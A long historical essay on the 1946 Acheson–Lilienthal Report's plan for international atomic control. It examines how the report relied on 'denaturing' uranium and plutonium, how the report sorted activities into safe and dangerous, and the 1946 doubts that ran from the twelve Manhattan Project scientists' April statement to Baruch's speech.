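# The denaturing of fissile material in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report: a failed technical premise and its lessons for AI governance

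## The 1946 plan and the materials it had to control

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, formally *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is a United States government document of March 1946 that set out how nations could develop atomic energy without arming themselves with atomic bombs. It proposed that an international body own every mine, plant and reactor that could feed a weapons programme, and that nations run the rest of the field themselves. Nations would also receive some bomb material in altered form. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs. He and his four co-authors told the public that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured" by mixing them with another isotope, or variant, of the same element, so that they would still run a reactor but would not readily make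 a bomb. This was partly true of uranium, because the diluted material makes no practical bomb until someone separates the isotopes again, but it was false of plutonium, because a competent designer can make a bomb from the mixture without separating the isotopes.

### Uranium, plutonium and the chain reaction

An element's chemistry depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, which is 92 for uranium and 94 for plutonium. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. The number in an isotope's name is its total of protons and neutrons, so uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. These two isotopes are almost identical chemically, but their nuclei react very differently to a stray neutron.

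When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, is below 1. A reactor holds k at 1, while a bomb needs k well above 1 for a very short time. At k = 2, fissions double with every generation. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so some 80 doublings would be enough to split them all. A generation lasts roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, so this would take less than a microsecond. In practice, the bomb blows itself apart before most of the material has reacted.

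Material that can sustain such a chain reaction is called fissile. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, which is fissile. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting and cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, so a lump of natural uranium will not explode, however large it is.

One route from ore to bomb is enrichment, or raising the share of uranium-235. This isotope is chemically almost identical to the more common uranium-238, so engineers have to exploit the difference in weight, which is little more than 1%. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier raises the share of uranium-235 by less than half a percent of its value, so the gas has to pass through thousands of them.

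The other route uses a reactor. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, and if a material such as graphite slows them down, even natural uranium can sustain a controlled chain reaction. Some of the neutrons are absorbed by uranium-238, which becomes uranium-239 and decays within days, by way of neptunium, into fissile plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, ordinary chemistry can extract it from the spent uranium. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the wartime bombs this way. Thorium, another heavy metal, turns into fissile uranium-233 in a reactor, but uranium or some other fissile material must first supply the neutrons.

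A purely peaceful programme would need the same equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs, and any reactor containing uranium-238 makes plutonium, whatever its purpose. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article for Los Alamos, that the United States guarded reactor technology so closely after the war because anyone who could build a reactor for power could build one for weapons plutonium. Barnard and colleagues called the peaceful and military lines of development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course, and they based most of their argument on that overlap.

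### The authors and their assignment

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr appealed for early international control during the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) places his proposals of July 1944 first in its list of such plans. Governments took up the subject publicly after Hiroshima. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. They asked for a United Nations commission on the problem. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946.

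The United States now needed a position to take there. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had set up a committee on 7 January under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leading organisers of wartime science; General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee decided it could not discuss safeguards without a plan for them to protect, so on 23 January it asked a five-man Board of Consultants to draft one.

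David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the Board. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas came from the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne came from General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. Summerscales describes him as the report's primary author, and *Negotiating International Control*, an official Department of Energy history, describes the Board as following his lead on the central proposal. The report's technical judgements therefore depended heavily on Oppenheimer, although Thomas and Winne had worked on the Manhattan Project.

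The five worked almost exclusively on the report for more than seven weeks. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, showed Acheson's committee a draft in early March, and revised it twice after long discussions. The final text is dated 16 March 1946. Acheson sent it to Byrnes the next day with a covering letter, and the department released it to the public on 28 March, as a State Department (1946) press notice of 9 April confirms. Byrnes offered it as a basis for discussion, not as policy. Secrecy rules still applied, and the Board acknowledged leaving out some of the facts behind its conclusions, so outside readers had to take part of the technical case on trust.

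### Why the Board rejected inspection alone

The Board started from the obvious plan in early 1946, which was to outlaw the bomb, let every nation develop atomic power, and send international inspectors to check. Its members eventually concluded unanimously that this plan offered no prospect of security.

Part of their case was technical. An inspector at a national plutonium reactor would see the same machinery whether the government wanted electricity or bombs. The inspector would have to judge intent, or else follow the material from the mine along every path that could lead to a weapon. After consulting a Manhattan Project committee under Manson Benedict, whose division had worked on the design of the diffusion plant, the Board concluded that no single checkpoint was reliable enough to serve as the only safeguard, and that inspectors would need to know the plants as thoroughly as the operators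 did. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind in a new field, and its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

Inspection would also have burdened the people involved. The Board cited an estimate that one diffusion plant under national control would need 300 inspectors. They would have to read meters, audit accounts, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The Board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It foresaw bribes, threats and accusations of both, and doubted that good scientists would take on what it called an "immense and dreary task".

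The Board, however, was most concerned about rivalry between nations. Even if every government signed the ban in good faith, each would still own uranium and reactors that it could use to make bombs, and would know that its neighbours did too. Fear of a neighbour's secret programme would then give a government a reason to start its own. More inspectors would do little to reduce that fear, because it comes from national control of the plants. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) identifies this political problem as the main basis for all the Board's proposals.

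The argument is strong, but the Board did not show how it reached the figure of 300, and its verdict of "no prospect" went further than later experience supports. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, oversees plants that nations own, which is close to the arrangement the Board dismissed. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons, which is much the kind of diversion the Board feared. Many other countries have run reactors under inspection for decades without building bombs. The Board's own plan also relied on inspectors, but it aimed to reduce their job to one they could do.

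### The Atomic Development Authority

The Board proposed to make violations easier to detect by changing what counted as one. An Atomic Development Authority, an agency of the United Nations, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. No government could lawfully do any of these things for any purpose. A nation that opened a uranium mine would be in violation immediately, and other nations would not have to wait to see how it used the ore.

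Detecting a banned operation is much easier than proving that a permitted one serves a forbidden purpose. The Board also thought it impossible to hide a weapons programme large enough to matter, because it would need a supply of ore, a refinery, a reactor or an enrichment plant, and a weapons works. Starting controls with ore made sense because no other natural material could begin a chain reaction, and the Board believed that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions.

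Ownership also dealt with the staffing problem. Engineers who would never spend a career auditing other people's reactors might well join an organisation that designed its own. They would visit national laboratories as advisers and colleagues, inspect them in the course of that work, and know enough to notice something odd.

None of this would stop a government from sending troops into an Authority plant on its own soil, and the Board admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those within its borders, other nations would have similar facilities in theirs. This is closer to deterrence than to control, and it works only if the seizure leaves the others enough warning time, meaning the interval between a visible violation and a usable weapon. The Board therefore wanted the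 Authority to keep its stocks denatured, or too dilute for bombs, as far as practicable.

Denaturing also helped the Board avoid making the Authority a vast monopoly that ran all of atomic energy. The Board left to nations the activities it classed as safe, including research reactors and some power reactors, which would run on denatured fuel leased from the Authority. Without denaturing, the Board would have had little basis for letting nations run power reactors.

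### The Baruch Plan and the deadlock

President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version of the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: a treaty banning the bomb, destruction of all existing bombs within three months, and a system of control afterwards, with the veto intact. On 31 December the commission approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no prospect of adoption.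 Milder terms might not have saved it. According to the Department of Energy history, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that his government wanted no outside interference or control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* dates Stalin's crash bomb programme to August 1945 and quotes Gromyko's conclusion, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The two governments had quarrelled over the veto, inspection and whether the American bombs should go before or after controls were in place, and the Authority was never created to test denaturing in practice.

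## How the report sorted activities into safe and dangerous

The Board of Consultants had to tell governments which activities they would hand to the Atomic Development Authority and which they could keep. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does this in a short chapter, with a general rule for what counts as dangerous, two tests for particular installations, and a list of seven activities with a judgment on each.

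### Three problems on the way to a bomb

A government that wants an atomic bomb has to find the raw material, turn it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and make a weapon from it. The Board called an activity dangerous if it helped with any of these three steps.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore classed a uranium mine as dangerous even though its owner would still need a reactor or an enrichment plant, and a bomb factory as dangerous even if someone else controlled the fissile material. A ban on only the last step, making the bomb, would be hard to enforce because that step is the easiest to hide. In December 1946, the United Nations (1946) judged in its Atomic Energy Commission's first report that inspectors would find it almost impossible to detect secret bomb manufacture itself, because the work needs only small buildings with no distinguishing features. This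 was another reason to begin controls with the ore.

The rule also covered plants that a government could convert. The Board counted a reactor as already dangerous if its operator could make it produce bomb material through fairly minor changes in how it ran. As with the ban on national mines, the owner's plans made no difference. A safe activity had to be "physically incapable" of contributing to a weapon, even with very little supervision and regardless of what its operators wanted.

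### Two tests for an installation

Applying the three problems strictly would have put almost every reactor under the Authority, since every reactor contains fissile material. The Board therefore allowed exceptions based on two tests. The first was quantity, since a laboratory with a few grams of uranium-235 has far too little for a bomb. The second was denaturing, which the Board believed would make the material unusable in effective bombs until someone removed the added isotope. Together the two tests give four cases.

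| | Less than a bomb's worth | A bomb's worth or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Denatured** | Safe, if the installation does not itself make large amounts of bomb material | Possibly safe, with some supervision |
| **Not denatured** | Possibly safe, with some supervision | Dangerous |

The first case has a condition because a reactor can start with little fissile material and make more. The Board also put large amounts of material that was "not necessarily denatured" in the dangerous class, so a government could not keep a large stock merely because it might be harmless.

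The chapter doesn't say how much fissile material a bomb needs, or how much of the second isotope would be needed to denature it. Both figures were sensitive in 1946. The only published estimate the United Nations scientists could cite was a 1941 prediction that the critical size, the smallest amount that will explode, was between 2 and 100 kilograms. Without these figures, readers outside the Manhattan Project could follow the Board's logic but not apply it to an actual reactor.

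The table also treats two different situations alike. A small stock of undenatured material is harmless as long as someone keeps track of how many such stocks there are, because the owner would have to collect many of them to make a bomb. The owner of a large denatured stock already has enough material for a bomb, so that stock is harmless only if denaturing works.

### The seven activities

The Board was most confident that tracers were safe, and saw no reason to limit their use. Tracers are small quantities of radioactive material that a doctor or chemist can follow through a body or a chemical process by the radiation they give off.

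*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also classed as safe small reactors that ran on denatured uranium-235 or plutonium, at a power too low to make militarily useful amounts of new fissile material. Such a reactor would supply neutrons for research in physics, chemistry and biology, and could make radioactive materials that decay too quickly to be shipped from a distant plant. Under the licensing scheme, a government would submit the design and obtain a licence along with the leased fuel. Scientists from the Authority would visit from time to time.

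The safety of these reactors depended on a power limit that the Board left for the Authority to set. According to the United Nations figures, a reactor that burns a kilogram of uranium-235 a day gives off about a million kilowatts of heat. The wartime experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, designed for 1,000 kilowatts, would have burned about a gram a day. A reactor of that size filled with natural uranium can make at most about a gram of plutonium a day. The Nagasaki bomb contained roughly 6 kilograms, so one such reactor would need about 16 years to make enough plutonium for another bomb. A lecture on the plan, Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, similarly gives a figure of a decade or more.

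The Board also wrote that even a dozen or more research reactors in one country would pose no real danger. But twelve reactors of the Oak Ridge size, running on natural uranium, could make 6 kilograms of plutonium in less than a year and a half. The Board's claim therefore holds only if the Authority sets the power limit well below 1,000 kilowatts or keeps natural uranium out of the reactors. The United Nations commission was more careful. It accepted licences and periodic inspection for small research reactors, but warned that a number of them together might be as dangerous as one large reactor.

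Power reactors on denatured fuel were the third and last safe activity, and the Board had more doubts about them.

Its list of dangerous activities closely follows the three problems. The list includes prospecting for, mining and refining uranium, which supply the raw material, and the same operations with thorium, which the Board thought somewhat less dangerous. It also includes every method then known of enriching uranium to obtain uranium-235, as well as reactors built to make plutonium and the chemical plants that extract it. The last entry is research and development on atomic explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued against banning this research outright, on the grounds that a ban would be hard to enforce and that continued ignorance of such weapons would itself be a danger. The Board assigned the work to the Authority because the alternative was to leave it to rival governments.

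Natural uranium shows why the three problems and the two tests have to be read together. It will not explode, but a reactor turns it into plutonium, so it helps to solve the problem of fissile material. The Board never proposed to leave it in national hands, and the Authority was to keep it out of the power reactors that nations ran. Nuclear Policy 101 nevertheless counts it among the Board's safe materials, on the ground that nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it.

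### A power reactor on denatured fuel

The Board had in mind power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts but did not state whether it meant heat or electricity. If it meant heat, the United Nations figure implies that the smallest would burn about 36 kilograms of fissile material a year and the largest about 365. A power station would therefore handle far more fissile material than any laboratory, and its owner would probably have several bombs' worth on site. Power reactors fail the test of quantity, so their place on the safe list depends on denatured fuel and supervision.

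The Authority would have to make sure that the reactor burned fissile material without producing more. An operator could produce more by replacing some of the inert metal in the structure with uranium or thorium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested building the structure from iron or lead that nobody could remove, with no place for uranium or thorium. The Authority would review the design and perhaps inspect the construction. Its engineers would then visit often enough to see whether anything had changed.

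A government that decided to turn the fuel into bombs anyway would first have to shut down the reactor, losing the power it supplied. It would then have to chemically remove the fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments that build up in used fuel, while working behind heavy shielding. Next it would have to separate the fissile isotope from the denaturant, which the Board called a fairly major technical undertaking. It would also need a factory to make the weapons. The Board estimated that "some two or three years" might pass before the material from one reactor became a small number of bombs.

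That compares well with the Board's estimate in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a government seizing one of the Authority's own plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. But the Board did not show how it arrived at two or three years, and the figure makes most sense if the government starts building its separation plant when it takes the fuel. A government that had secretly built the plant beforehand would need much less time.

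The Board called power reactors "more marginal" than tracers and research reactors. They held more material, needed closer watching, and did not really meet the Board's definition of a safe activity. A reactor whose fuel can become bombs in two or three years is physically capable of contributing to a weapon, though slowly and in a way that other governments would probably notice. The Board had moved from a standard of impossibility to one of delay, which is reasonable but depends on getting the length of the delay right. It thought it fortunate that no such reactor could run until the Authority had built up a stock of fuel, because that would leave several years for further study.

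The Board's claim that these reactors would make no new fissile material also has a gap. The obvious isotope for denaturing uranium-235 is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium after capturing a neutron. If uranium-238 in the fuel captured only one neutron for every ten fissions, a reactor burning a kilogram a day would make about 100 grams of plutonium a day, or some 36 kilograms a year. The Board ruled out "additional" uranium, but denatured uranium fuel would still contain uranium-238. The Board presumably expected the resulting plutonium to be denatured as well, in which case its argument depended on denaturing both the uranium and the plutonium.

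### Why about half of atomic power could be national

Safe reactors used up fissile material that only the Authority's dangerous plants could make. Reactors that make plutonium also give off a great deal of heat. The wartime plants ran too cool to turn that heat into electricity, but the Board expected engineers to learn how. It estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, so roughly half of atomic power would belong to the Authority and half could be open to nations and companies.

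The chapter does not include the calculation, but the physics leads to about the same answer. Of the two or three neutrons from each fission, one has to cause the next fission, and others escape or disappear into the reactor's materials. In reactors of the kind then running, at most about one was left to turn a nucleus of uranium-238 into plutonium. Let *c* be the number of plutonium nuclei made for each fission in the dangerous reactor. If each of these nuclei later splits in a safe reactor and releases about the same energy, the safe reactors' share of all the power is

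*c* / (1 + *c*).

The share is one half when *c* = 1 and about 44% when *c* = 0.8. The Board's figure is a fair approximation but somewhat high for 1946, because some plutonium nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting.

This reasoning applies only to plutonium. An enrichment plant consumes a lot of power and generates none, so the Authority would not produce a matching kilowatt for each one that nations generated from uranium-235. But the Board had good reason to think mainly of plutonium. The United Nations scientists calculated that the uranium mined in a year before the war, about 1,000 tons, contained some 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235. At an efficiency of 10%, that would provide only two million kilowatts of electricity for a year. If reactors could convert all the uranium and thorium into fissile material, they could provide several hundred million. Large-scale atomic power therefore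 seemed to require plutonium, including the half of that power that the Board meant to leave to nations.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed different location rules for dangerous plants and safe reactors. Strategic balance would decide which countries got the dangerous plants, whether or not they needed the electricity. The host government could choose the site within its borders and would receive the power, as electricity at the plant or as steam. Safe reactors could go where they were most useful. The Board suggested competitive bids, in which a country with little coal, oil or water power would offer more than a country with plenty.

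### Why the Board wanted a safe category

The Board thought that giving the Authority a monopoly over every activity, though simpler, might make international control politically impossible. It said a monopoly would disrupt industrial practice in the United States, for example, and that people everywhere would find it hard to live under. As resentment grew, the plan's security purpose might lose support. The Board also expected a complete monopoly to cause some of the suspicion and deceit that it feared from inspection alone.

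The Board also worried that the Authority, with no competitors and no informed outsiders, could become bureaucratic and inbred. If universities and companies ran their own reactors, they would employ people who understood the subject and could challenge the Authority's experts. The Board even wanted some outside experts to take part in the dangerous work. This would also help the Authority's staff hear early about new developments elsewhere.

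The safe activities were also valuable in themselves. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* draws here on an unpublished study for the Secretary of War's Interim Committee on atomic energy, by a panel of the physicists Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel thought atomic energy would probably do more good as a research tool than as a source of power. It hoped for cancer treatments and a better understanding of living things. It expected large power units to supplement coal and oil within a few years, but saw no scientific basis for small ones in cars or aircraft. If the panel was right, nations without power reactors would still get most of the benefits of atomic energy. Oppenheimer helped write both documents, so the Board's agreement with the panel adds little independent support.

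Power mattered more for politics than for science, because a government might accept international mines and enrichment plants if it could still build its own power stations. This was a large part of what the Board had to offer, but the Board said openly that safe operations were possible only while dangerous ones went on alongside them. Every national power station would need fresh fuel from the Authority, so no country could have an independent atomic industry.

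### What stays on the safe list without denaturing

If denaturing fails completely, the upper row of the table disappears. Small stocks may still be safe under supervision, but large stocks are dangerous. The four activities classed as dangerous remain so, since none was classed that way because of denaturing.

Tracers also still count as safe, because they are not bomb material. Small research reactors can still count as safe because they hold so little material, though with less margin. The Board wrote that even the combined fuel of many such reactors would offer no practical way to make a weapon, but this is no longer true if the fuel can be used in a weapon as it is. Someone then has to add up both the fuel in each country and the plutonium its reactors could make. The United Nations commission's conditions for research reactors took account of both totals and did not depend on denaturing.

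Without denaturing, power reactors no longer count as safe. They hold too much material to qualify on the basis of quantity, and the Board's estimate of two or three years no longer holds without the separation step. Radioactivity would still give used fuel some protection. The United Nations commission noted that it would be easy to detect and would probably kill anyone who tried to steal the fuel without heavy shielding. Fresh fuel has no such protection. The commission warned that highly enriched or pure material could be in a weapon within a few days, and it wanted the international agency to store and handle all such fuel in transit. It accepted that denatured fuel might prove effective but would not rely on it. It concluded that international management might in many cases be the only adequate safeguard for reactors, and that power reactors burning prepared fuel could be just as dangerous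 as plutonium producers of the same capacity.

The outcome is less severe if denaturing works for uranium and fails only for plutonium. Reactors on dilute uranium could remain in national hands, as long as the Authority controlled enrichment and took back the used fuel, which would contain plutonium. But the Board's estimate of one safe kilowatt for each dangerous one assumed that nations would burn plutonium. Without that fuel, the national share of atomic power would depend on how much uranium-235 the Authority could supply, and the Authority would have to run every plutonium-burning reactor itself. It would then come close to having the complete monopoly on large-scale atomic power that the Board had tried to avoid.

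## What the report claimed for denaturing, and how the claim was qualified in 1946

The Board of Consultants' case for leaving power reactors to nations depended on denaturing. The Board explained the idea in only two paragraphs, and readers in 1946 differed widely on how strong a claim it was making.

### A firm claim about the present and a hedged one about the future

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured. The denatured materials would "not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives", but would work in reactors with "no essential loss" of effectiveness. The Board explained that they were safer in the sense that nobody could use them for "effective atomic explosives" by any method known in 1946 without first removing the denaturant. A better bomb design might make that step unnecessary, but the Board called that prospect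 "dubious" and was certain that it would take "a very major scientific and technical effort".

The denaturant could be removed from both materials. The Board thought this would require a good deal of scientific and engineering skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

The report warned almost immediately that, although denatured materials were unsuitable for bombs "as the art now stands", developments that did "not appear to be in principle impossible" might change that. The Board gave this as an example of why someone would have to keep reconsidering the line between safe and dangerous activities. At the end of the chapter, it added that the line "will not stay fixed" and that no control agency deserved confidence unless it was competent to redraw the line.

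The Board could call a better bomb design both possible and unlikely without contradicting itself, but its caution was only about the future. It had no doubts about what a bomb-maker could do in March 1946, and it made the same claim for plutonium as for uranium.

The claim also depends heavily on what "effective" means. The Board did not say how big an explosion had to be to count. If it meant only a bomb that performed as designed, its sentence could be literally true even though a country could use denatured plutonium to build a weapon that wrecked the centre of a city.

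### Why the denaturant had to be an isotope of the same element

The word "denaturing" comes from the alcohol trade. Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding something poisonous or foul-tasting that is hard to remove, so that people can burn it or clean with it but not drink it.

A denaturant for fissile material has to be an isotope of the same element, because chemists could remove any other element much as they extracted plutonium from spent uranium at Hanford. An isotope of the same element goes through each chemical step alongside the fissile atoms, so a government would need a plant like the one at Oak Ridge to separate it.

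The denaturant also has to make the material unusable in a bomb while leaving it usable in a reactor. In April 1946 a group of Manhattan Project scientists explained in a State Department press release that this was possible because a good explosive and a good reactor fuel depend partly on different properties. They did not name those properties, but the physics is now well known. A reactor that slows its neutrons can run on very dilute uranium-235, but a bomb has no time to slow them, so dilution impairs it far more.

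Plutonium-240 interferes with a bomb in another way. Its nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons. A few more neutrons make no difference to a running reactor, which is already full of them, but in a bomb a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the parts are in position. The Board used "denaturing" both for this effect and for that of uranium-238, which prevents the chain reaction from growing fast enough.

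### The plutonium trouble of 1944

Scientists at Los Alamos had first encountered plutonium-240 as a nuisance. When a plutonium-239 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, but sometimes it becomes plutonium-240 instead. The longer uranium stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in the plutonium made from it.

The physicist Emilio Segrè and his group moved to Los Alamos in the summer of 1943 to measure how often the isotopes of uranium and plutonium split on their own. Bernstein (2007), in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*, points out that physicists had expected a high rate for some isotopes but were surprised by how much plutonium-240 reactor-made plutonium contained. Earlier samples, made in particle accelerators, had contained very little. Reactor-made samples reached the laboratory in the spring of 1944, and by July its leaders had given up on the plutonium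 bomb they were designing.

That bomb was to work like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about a thousand neutrons a second, so six kilograms of plutonium containing 1% of it would emit roughly 60,000 a second, or about six in a ten-thousandth of a second. A gun takes at least that long to bring the pieces together, so the chain reaction would almost certainly have started too early.

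The laboratory switched to implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The critical part of the squeeze takes a few millionths of a second, during which the same six kilograms would emit, on average, well under one neutron. Uranium-235 does not have this problem, and the Hiroshima bomb kept the gun design, as Bernstein notes.

The idea of adding plutonium-240 on purpose, or leaving it in, follows easily from this history. The Board did not credit anyone with the idea. It hardly needed outside help, since its members included Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos through the crisis, and Charles Thomas, who had been the Manhattan Project's general adviser on chemistry.

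The same history should have made them cautious. Plutonium-240 had made one bomb design unworkable, but a year later, in July 1945, the laboratory tested a design that worked despite it. The Board's phrase about a very major effort fits that year of work, which was over before the Board used the phrase. It was still uncertain how well an implosion bomb would work with much more plutonium-240 than the wartime plutonium contained, but Oppenheimer had had estimates bearing on that since July 1945.

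### What secrecy kept readers from checking

The Board named neither denaturant. Naming uranium-238 would have revealed little, because any physicist could guess it. Plutonium-240 was more sensitive, because explaining why it spoiled a bomb would have shown readers why a gun-type bomb could not use plutonium. They could then have inferred that the Nagasaki bomb worked in some other way. The Board probably kept silent mainly because the government was still keeping implosion secret.

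Secrecy also left other parts of the plan unexplained. Leneice Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, gives thorium as an example. The Board wanted to keep thorium out of national reactors but did not say why, because the fact that neutrons turn thorium into fissile uranium-233 was still secret in 1946.

An outside scientist could therefore guess the method but could not tell whether the claim was true, because he did not know how much denaturant was needed or how much that amount would impair a bomb. Oppenheimer himself briefed members of Congress, but according to the historian Gregg Herken's notes for chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the explanation of denaturing baffled them, and they said they were sorry there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace.

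This was awkward for a plan that was meant to work without secrecy. Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that Oppenheimer wanted international control to rest on control of uranium rather than on secrecy. The Board expected atomic secrets to disappear once the plan was fully working, but governments had to decide whether to join before then, and they had to take the Board's word on denaturing.

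The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos, as Summerscales also recounts, so despite the secrecy, Soviet physicists may have been better placed than American voters to judge the claim.

### *Time* magazine's reading

Time magazine quoted the Board's sentence about denaturing, calling it cryptic and the "heart & soul" of the report. Time said that the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing, that the Board proposed to distribute the "harmless" materials freely, and that only a handful of insiders knew how denaturing worked.

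This overstated the plan in one respect, because the Authority would have licensed and supervised the reactors that used the fuel. But the magazine was closer to the truth about the dependence itself than the plan's defenders liked to admit.

### The statement of 9 April 1946

Within two weeks of the report's release, the State Department was worried enough by the public discussion to consult General Groves. He called together twelve people who had worked on the bomb and were still employed by the Manhattan Project or advising it. They included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, Robert Bacher, who had headed its physics division, and Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium. The group wrote several papers. On 9 April the State Department released the one that was fit for publication.

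The twelve were well qualified but not independent of the Board. Oppenheimer and Thomas had sat on it, and Manson Benedict had advised it about inspection. Even so, they made weaker claims than the Board on almost every point.

| | The Board, March 1946 | The twelve scientists, April 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| **Making a bomb from denatured material** | Not possible by known methods, if the explosive is to be effective | Possible in some cases, with effectiveness reduced "by a large factor" |
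| **Removing the denaturant** | Needs complex plants and a large effort | Takes one to three years, or some months if the plants already exist |
| **Use in reactors** | No essential loss | Varies with the material; precise estimates need more experience |
| **Place in the control system** | Allows national power reactors, with some supervision | Probably helpful, but cannot give safety alone |

The scientists' estimate of one to three years covered both building a separation plant and running it long enough to supply a significant number of bombs. Its lower end was a year below the two or three years the Board had suggested for the fuel of one power reactor. The scientists also wrote that it would be "unwise to rely on denaturing" for even a year's warning unless other governments had good reason to believe that no separation plants existed.

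That condition made denaturing depend on inspection, because the Authority would have to be sure that no country had a secret separation plant. The Board was confident that nobody could hide a weapons programme because such a programme would need much more than a separation plant, starting with ore. But a government that already held leased fuel would need only the plant and a workshop for the bombs.

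The scientists' most important concession was a single sentence saying that in some cases denaturing would not completely prevent the making of weapons but would reduce their effectiveness by a "large factor". They did not name the material or put a number on the factor. The material can only have been plutonium, since sufficiently diluted uranium cannot make a practical bomb. The Nagasaki bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. If the factor was ten, a similar bomb made with denatured material would still have had the force of about 2,000 tons, hundreds of times the power of the largest conventional bomb of the war.

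A government willing to accept a less powerful bomb would not need to remove the denaturant, so the estimate of one to three years would not apply to it. The scientists stated both the time needed to remove the denaturant and the reduced power of a bomb made without removing it, but they did not draw this conclusion, and a reader without secret information had no way to reach it.

They gave more space to a claim the Board had never made. They correctly pointed out that the report did not contend that a control system could rest "solely on denaturing", and that such a system would not be safe. This fairly answered the more excited newspaper readers, but it left open whether a nation could safely run a large power reactor on denatured plutonium, as the Board had said it could.

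### Doubts among diplomats

John Hancock, a member of Bernard Baruch's delegation, took notes when Oppenheimer explained the plan at Baruch's home on 5 April, four days before the scientists' statement appeared. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system entirely incompatible with the Soviet system of the time, but wanted the United States to make an honourable offer anyway to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. The published extract does not mention denaturing, but one of Hancock's own doubts bears directly on it.

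Hancock did not share Oppenheimer's great faith that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules. He wrote that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war, yet the other powers had failed to prepare. He called this the crux of the issue. The objection was serious because denaturing was never meant to stop a determined government. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Oppenheimer originally argued that the work of turning denatured fuel back into bomb material would alert the Authority in time for it to respond. Even if the physics was sound, an extra year of warning was worth little if no one would act on it.

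Other governments had also noticed the technical weakness. The *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, from a 1946 meeting that included Field Marshal Smuts of South Africa, record a remark that the proposed Authority's success seemed to depend on denaturing, about which "scientific opinion appeared to be sceptical". It is unclear from the passage whose opinion this was. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, so the British government, at least, could ask people who knew how the plutonium bomb worked.

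Before the United Nations talks opened, Baruch said that denaturing had inspired false hopes, as Wu reports in *The Baruch Plan*. In the speech of 14 June 1946 that launched the Baruch Plan, he told the delegates that the public seemed to have "overestimated" denaturing as a safety measure. He gave no technical grounds. He had little patience with technical advice. According to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, he told Vannevar Bush that he had dropped the scientists because he already knew all he wanted to know.

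Still, Baruch kept denaturing in his proposals. The Authority would lease denatured materials to nations for research and, to some extent, for power, under safeguards that he did not describe. He listed the illegal separation of material suitable for a bomb as a punishable offence, which would cover a government that removed the denaturant. A government that left the denaturant in and built a weaker bomb would not have committed that offence, but illegal possession of any atomic bomb was also punishable.

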